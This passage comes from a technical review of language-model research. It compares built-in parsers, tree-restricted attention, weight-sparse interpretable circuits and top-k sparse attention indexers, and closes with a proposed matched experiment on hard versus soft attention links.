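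A built-in parser also slows training. On English, 1,000 training steps took 10 minutes for the transformer, 14 for StructFormer and 28 for GPST. At those speeds, the 500,000 steps that Arps and colleagues planned for the best model of each design would take about three and a half days for the transformer and nearly ten for GPST. UDGN was generally the fastest of the three models with parsers. On strings with 64 types of bracket, 1,000 steps took 8 minutes for UDGN, 7 for the transformer and 38 for StructFormer. StructFormer's parser also needs memory that grows with the cube of the text's length.

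On English, StructFormer and UDGN scored three to seven points lower than the transformer on grammatical accuracy, and their graphs matched a parser's on only 14% to 26% of words. Probing the transformer would not have changed its accuracy of 76.3.

### Trees at larger scale

These models have only 15 million parameters, so the drawback might change with size. In *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 1 billion parameters to generate sentences along with their trees. An outside parser supplied the trees, so the study can't show what structure a model would learn on its own. It does separate the effect of having a tree from the effect of routing attention along it.

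The models write trees as brackets among the words:

(S Cats (VP chase mice VP) S)

Here S marks the sentence and VP the verb phrase. One version writes each closing bracket twice and applies ordinary attention to this text. Another, based on the earlier Transformer Grammars design, uses the tree to restrict attention. At the first closing bracket of a phrase, the model can attend only to the parts of that phrase. Later positions can't attend to those parts directly and have to use the vector at the closing bracket.

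Brackets make the text about three times as long, so a tree model also does more computation per word. To control for this, Wang and colleagues trained a model with two meaningless "pause" tokens after every word. The table shows their 500-million-parameter models, trained on BBC news.

| Added tokens | Attention | Perplexity | Summary quality (ROUGE) | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary | 14.03 | 23.1 | 72.3 |
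| Two pauses per word | Ordinary | 14.03 | 23.4 | 72.7 |
| Brackets | Ordinary | 13.95 | 23.6 | 83.7 |
| Brackets | Restricted by the tree | 15.47 | 20.7 | 83.3 |

With ordinary attention, brackets raised the BLiMP score by 11 points and slightly improved prediction. Restricting attention with the same trees raised perplexity by 11% and made summaries worse, with no gain in grammar. At 100 million parameters, the restricted model scored 1.8 points higher on BLiMP, but its perplexity was again worse. This is good evidence that providing the tree and restricting attention to it have different effects, and that the restriction causes most of the harm. In an earlier implementation, restricted attention also processed about 40% fewer tokens per second.

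The position of the brackets also mattered. When Wang and colleagues shuffled them among the words at 100 million parameters, the BLiMP score fell from 81.0 to 67.8, below the 70.8 of a model with no brackets. Part of the drop may come from the test, because the model trained on shuffled brackets was scoring sentences that had none.

At 1 billion parameters, after training on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text, the advantage was much smaller. The bracket model averaged 55.9% on eleven tasks, such as science questions and everyday reasoning, compared with 55.8% for the model with two pauses and 53.2% for the plain one. With BoolQ excluded, the pause model was slightly ahead. On BLiMP, the bracket model scored 81.0, the pause model 80.4 and the plain model 79.7. On another set of grammatical tests, the bracket model scored 2.4 points higher than the pause model.

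Wang and colleagues caution that the two experiments used different text and settings, so size alone may not explain the change. The plain model probably learned much of the grammar from its far larger training text. That would fit the results for StructFormer and UDGN, whose advantage in prediction also shrank as the text grew. Wang and colleagues didn't test restricted attention at 1 billion parameters, so we don't know how much it hurts performance at that scale.

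### Sparse weights instead of sparse links

Researchers can also leave attention soft and make the model's weights sparse. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained such models to predict Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron can read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream.

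They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks. The circuits in sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in dense models that predicted code equally well. An edge here is a nonzero weight, so unlike an attention edge, it applies at every position in every text.

One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A head in a later layer uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value, so the last position attends to the opening mark and copies its type. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It shows which token the head reads, why, and what information it copies, although the head still uses a softmax.

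Another circuit shows why reading single links can fail. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, a head attends almost equally to every token and averages a signal that is present only at opening brackets. The average indicates how deeply the list is nested. No single link is important, and a head that could read only one token could not compute the average. Gao and colleagues predicted from this circuit that a very long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. Very long lists did cause these mistakes, and dense models of similar ability made the same ones.

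Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as dense models of similar ability, a much larger increase than sparse attention requires. They doubt that such models will ever match the best ones. To explain an existing dense model, they trained a sparse one alongside it, with learned translations between the two models' hidden states. Changing the sparse model's signal for single or double quotation marks then changed which mark the dense model predicted. They tried this on only two tasks and call the results preliminary.

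Small circuits can also mislead. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026), a replication on simple stories, sparse models usually had smaller circuits too. But the pruning method also found a circuit for a nonsense task in which the model had to predict "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. That circuit was over 95% accurate with about 30 nodes, while the real task of choosing "he" or "she" took about 10.

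In one circuit for the real task, pruning removed the link a reader would want to see, which was a head's strong attention from the last word to the name. After pruning, the head attended evenly to all words, but the circuit still got the right answer because the remaining values were active only at names. Drori blames the pruning method rather than sparse training. Drori also set deleted nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average value, which may give more faithful but larger circuits.

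In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) switched off one weight at a time, without choosing a task in advance, and had a language model write a short rule for the contexts where predictions changed. A rule counted if restoring the weight only in those contexts undid at least three-quarters of the damage, restoring it everywhere else undid at most a quarter, and the rule held up reliably on new text. They found such rules for 15.0% of the nonzero weights they sampled in Gao's model and 9.6% in a sparse model that Drori had trained, compared with 1.5% in a dense model of the same design as Drori's and 0.4% in a small Pythia model.

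The difference is large, but the rules describe only when a weight matters and not what it computes. Most of them depend on one token or its immediate neighbours, and the sampled weights all came from feedforward layers. The study therefore provides little evidence about why one word attends to another.

Ordinary models may also need less rebuilding than these projects assume. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that the feedforward neurons of dense models form as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders produce. These autoencoders are extra networks trained to split hidden states into separate features. The researchers used the neurons to trace circuits directly, without changing the model.

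### Top-k attention in current models

The largest models with explicit routing use it to save time on long texts. According to Dilbaz, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-layer Indexer*, GLM-5, GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 use the same sparse attention as *DeepSeek-V3.2*. The indexer picks 2,048 earlier tokens for each query by giving every earlier token n a score for the current token t:

score(t, n) = Σₕ wₜₕ · max(qₜₕ · kₙₕ, 0)

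The sum runs over the indexer's own small heads, each with a weight w. The layer then applies ordinary soft attention to the tokens with the highest scores.

This choice is discrete, and anyone with the weights can inspect it, but it is far too coarse to be a parse. Hardly any sentence has 2,048 tokens, and the indexer excludes nothing from a text shorter than that. The choice also differs between layers. Dilbaz and colleagues divided the number of tokens that two adjacent layers both select by the number that at least one selects, and got about 0.42 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.26 for GLM-5. Adjacent layers therefore share roughly 1,200 of their 2,048 tokens in DeepSeek-V3.2 and 850 in GLM-5.

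To save time, Dilbaz and colleagues let each layer use an earlier layer's selection, without retraining the model. This alone made generation in *DeepSeek-V3.2* up to 26% faster. They also combined it with *IndexCache* (2026), which computes selections in only some layers and copies them to the others. With both methods, scores on long-text tests stayed within a few points of those for *IndexCache* alone. GLM-5.2 already shares selections between layers, with one indexer for every four layers. The models evidently still work with a fairly different set of links, perhaps because the most useful tokens appear in both selections.

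Newer designs make the selection even harder to read as links between words. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes layers that first compress the keys and values of several tokens into one entry and then select among those entries, so a link leads to a group of tokens rather than a single token. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a later model that uses a new version of this attention in 38 of its 40 layers. *LiteTopK* (2026) calls DeepSeek's sparse attention the foundation of widely deployed models.

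A few researchers have looked at what an indexer selects. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026) reports a test in which the model had to find one line in a long text. In the layer examined, the indexer selected 58% of the tokens in the right line for the words of the question, compared with an average of 22% across lines. Within that line, it favoured the item's name, its value and the connecting "is:". *LISA* (2026) shows the 256 tokens selected in each of two examples. Most were recent, and the rest included punctuation and tokens that tend to attract idle attention. Neither paper compares the selections with parses, and no published study seems to do so.

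### The missing experiment

No study described so far trains matched language models with soft and hard attention and compares the links the hard-attention model selects with those a probe finds in the soft-attention model. Studies have done each part of this separately, with different models, texts and scoring methods.

A fair comparison would use at least four designs of the same size, trained on the same text with the same vocabulary:

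- a transformer with soft attention
- a transformer that makes a hard choice of links
- a copy of the hard model with random links
- a soft transformer with pause tokens, to match any extra computation in the hard model

The random links should match the learned ones in number and distance and should not depend on the hidden states. Training all four from scratch avoids the problem Draye and colleagues ran into, where pruning moved much of the computation to new edges.

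Parsing scores should be compared between methods that use the same amount of human annotation. The hard model's links could beat the best single head in BERT and still lose to Clark's simplest trained probe, because that probe was trained on annotated parses. Researchers should therefore compare the raw links with attention read without training, then train the same kind of probe on both models. If the probe recovers much more accurate parses from the hard model's hidden states than the links provide, the links leave out much of the syntax the model has learned. All scores should use whole words and the same treebank, annotation scheme, and decoding method, and should be reported with a positional baseline.

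Kemal and Lieck's 96 runs varied widely, so ten random starts per design would be a reasonable minimum. Ten probes trained on the same annotated sentences will tend to give similar trees even if the models differ, so the researchers should measure agreement between runs using links that were not influenced by human parses.

They would then cut the links that the hard model chose and, in the soft model, the links that the probe found. In "The keys to the cabinet", for example, they could block attention from the last position to "keys" in every layer and measure how much the probability of "are" falls. One model may be more fragile than another, as in the SEWN comparison, so they should compare each fall with the fall from cutting links between unrelated words in the same model. Routing would have added something if its links predicted the effects of the cuts better than the probe's links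 did.

Finally, the researchers should report perplexity and BLiMP twice, after the same amount of text and after the same computing time, because counting only training steps can hide the extra time a slower design takes. The experiment is feasible at a small scale. Arps and colleagues first trained each of their 15-million-parameter models for 48 hours on one graphics processor. At that rate, forty models would take 1,920 processor-hours, less than a tenth of what Wang and colleagues report for their billion-parameter models.
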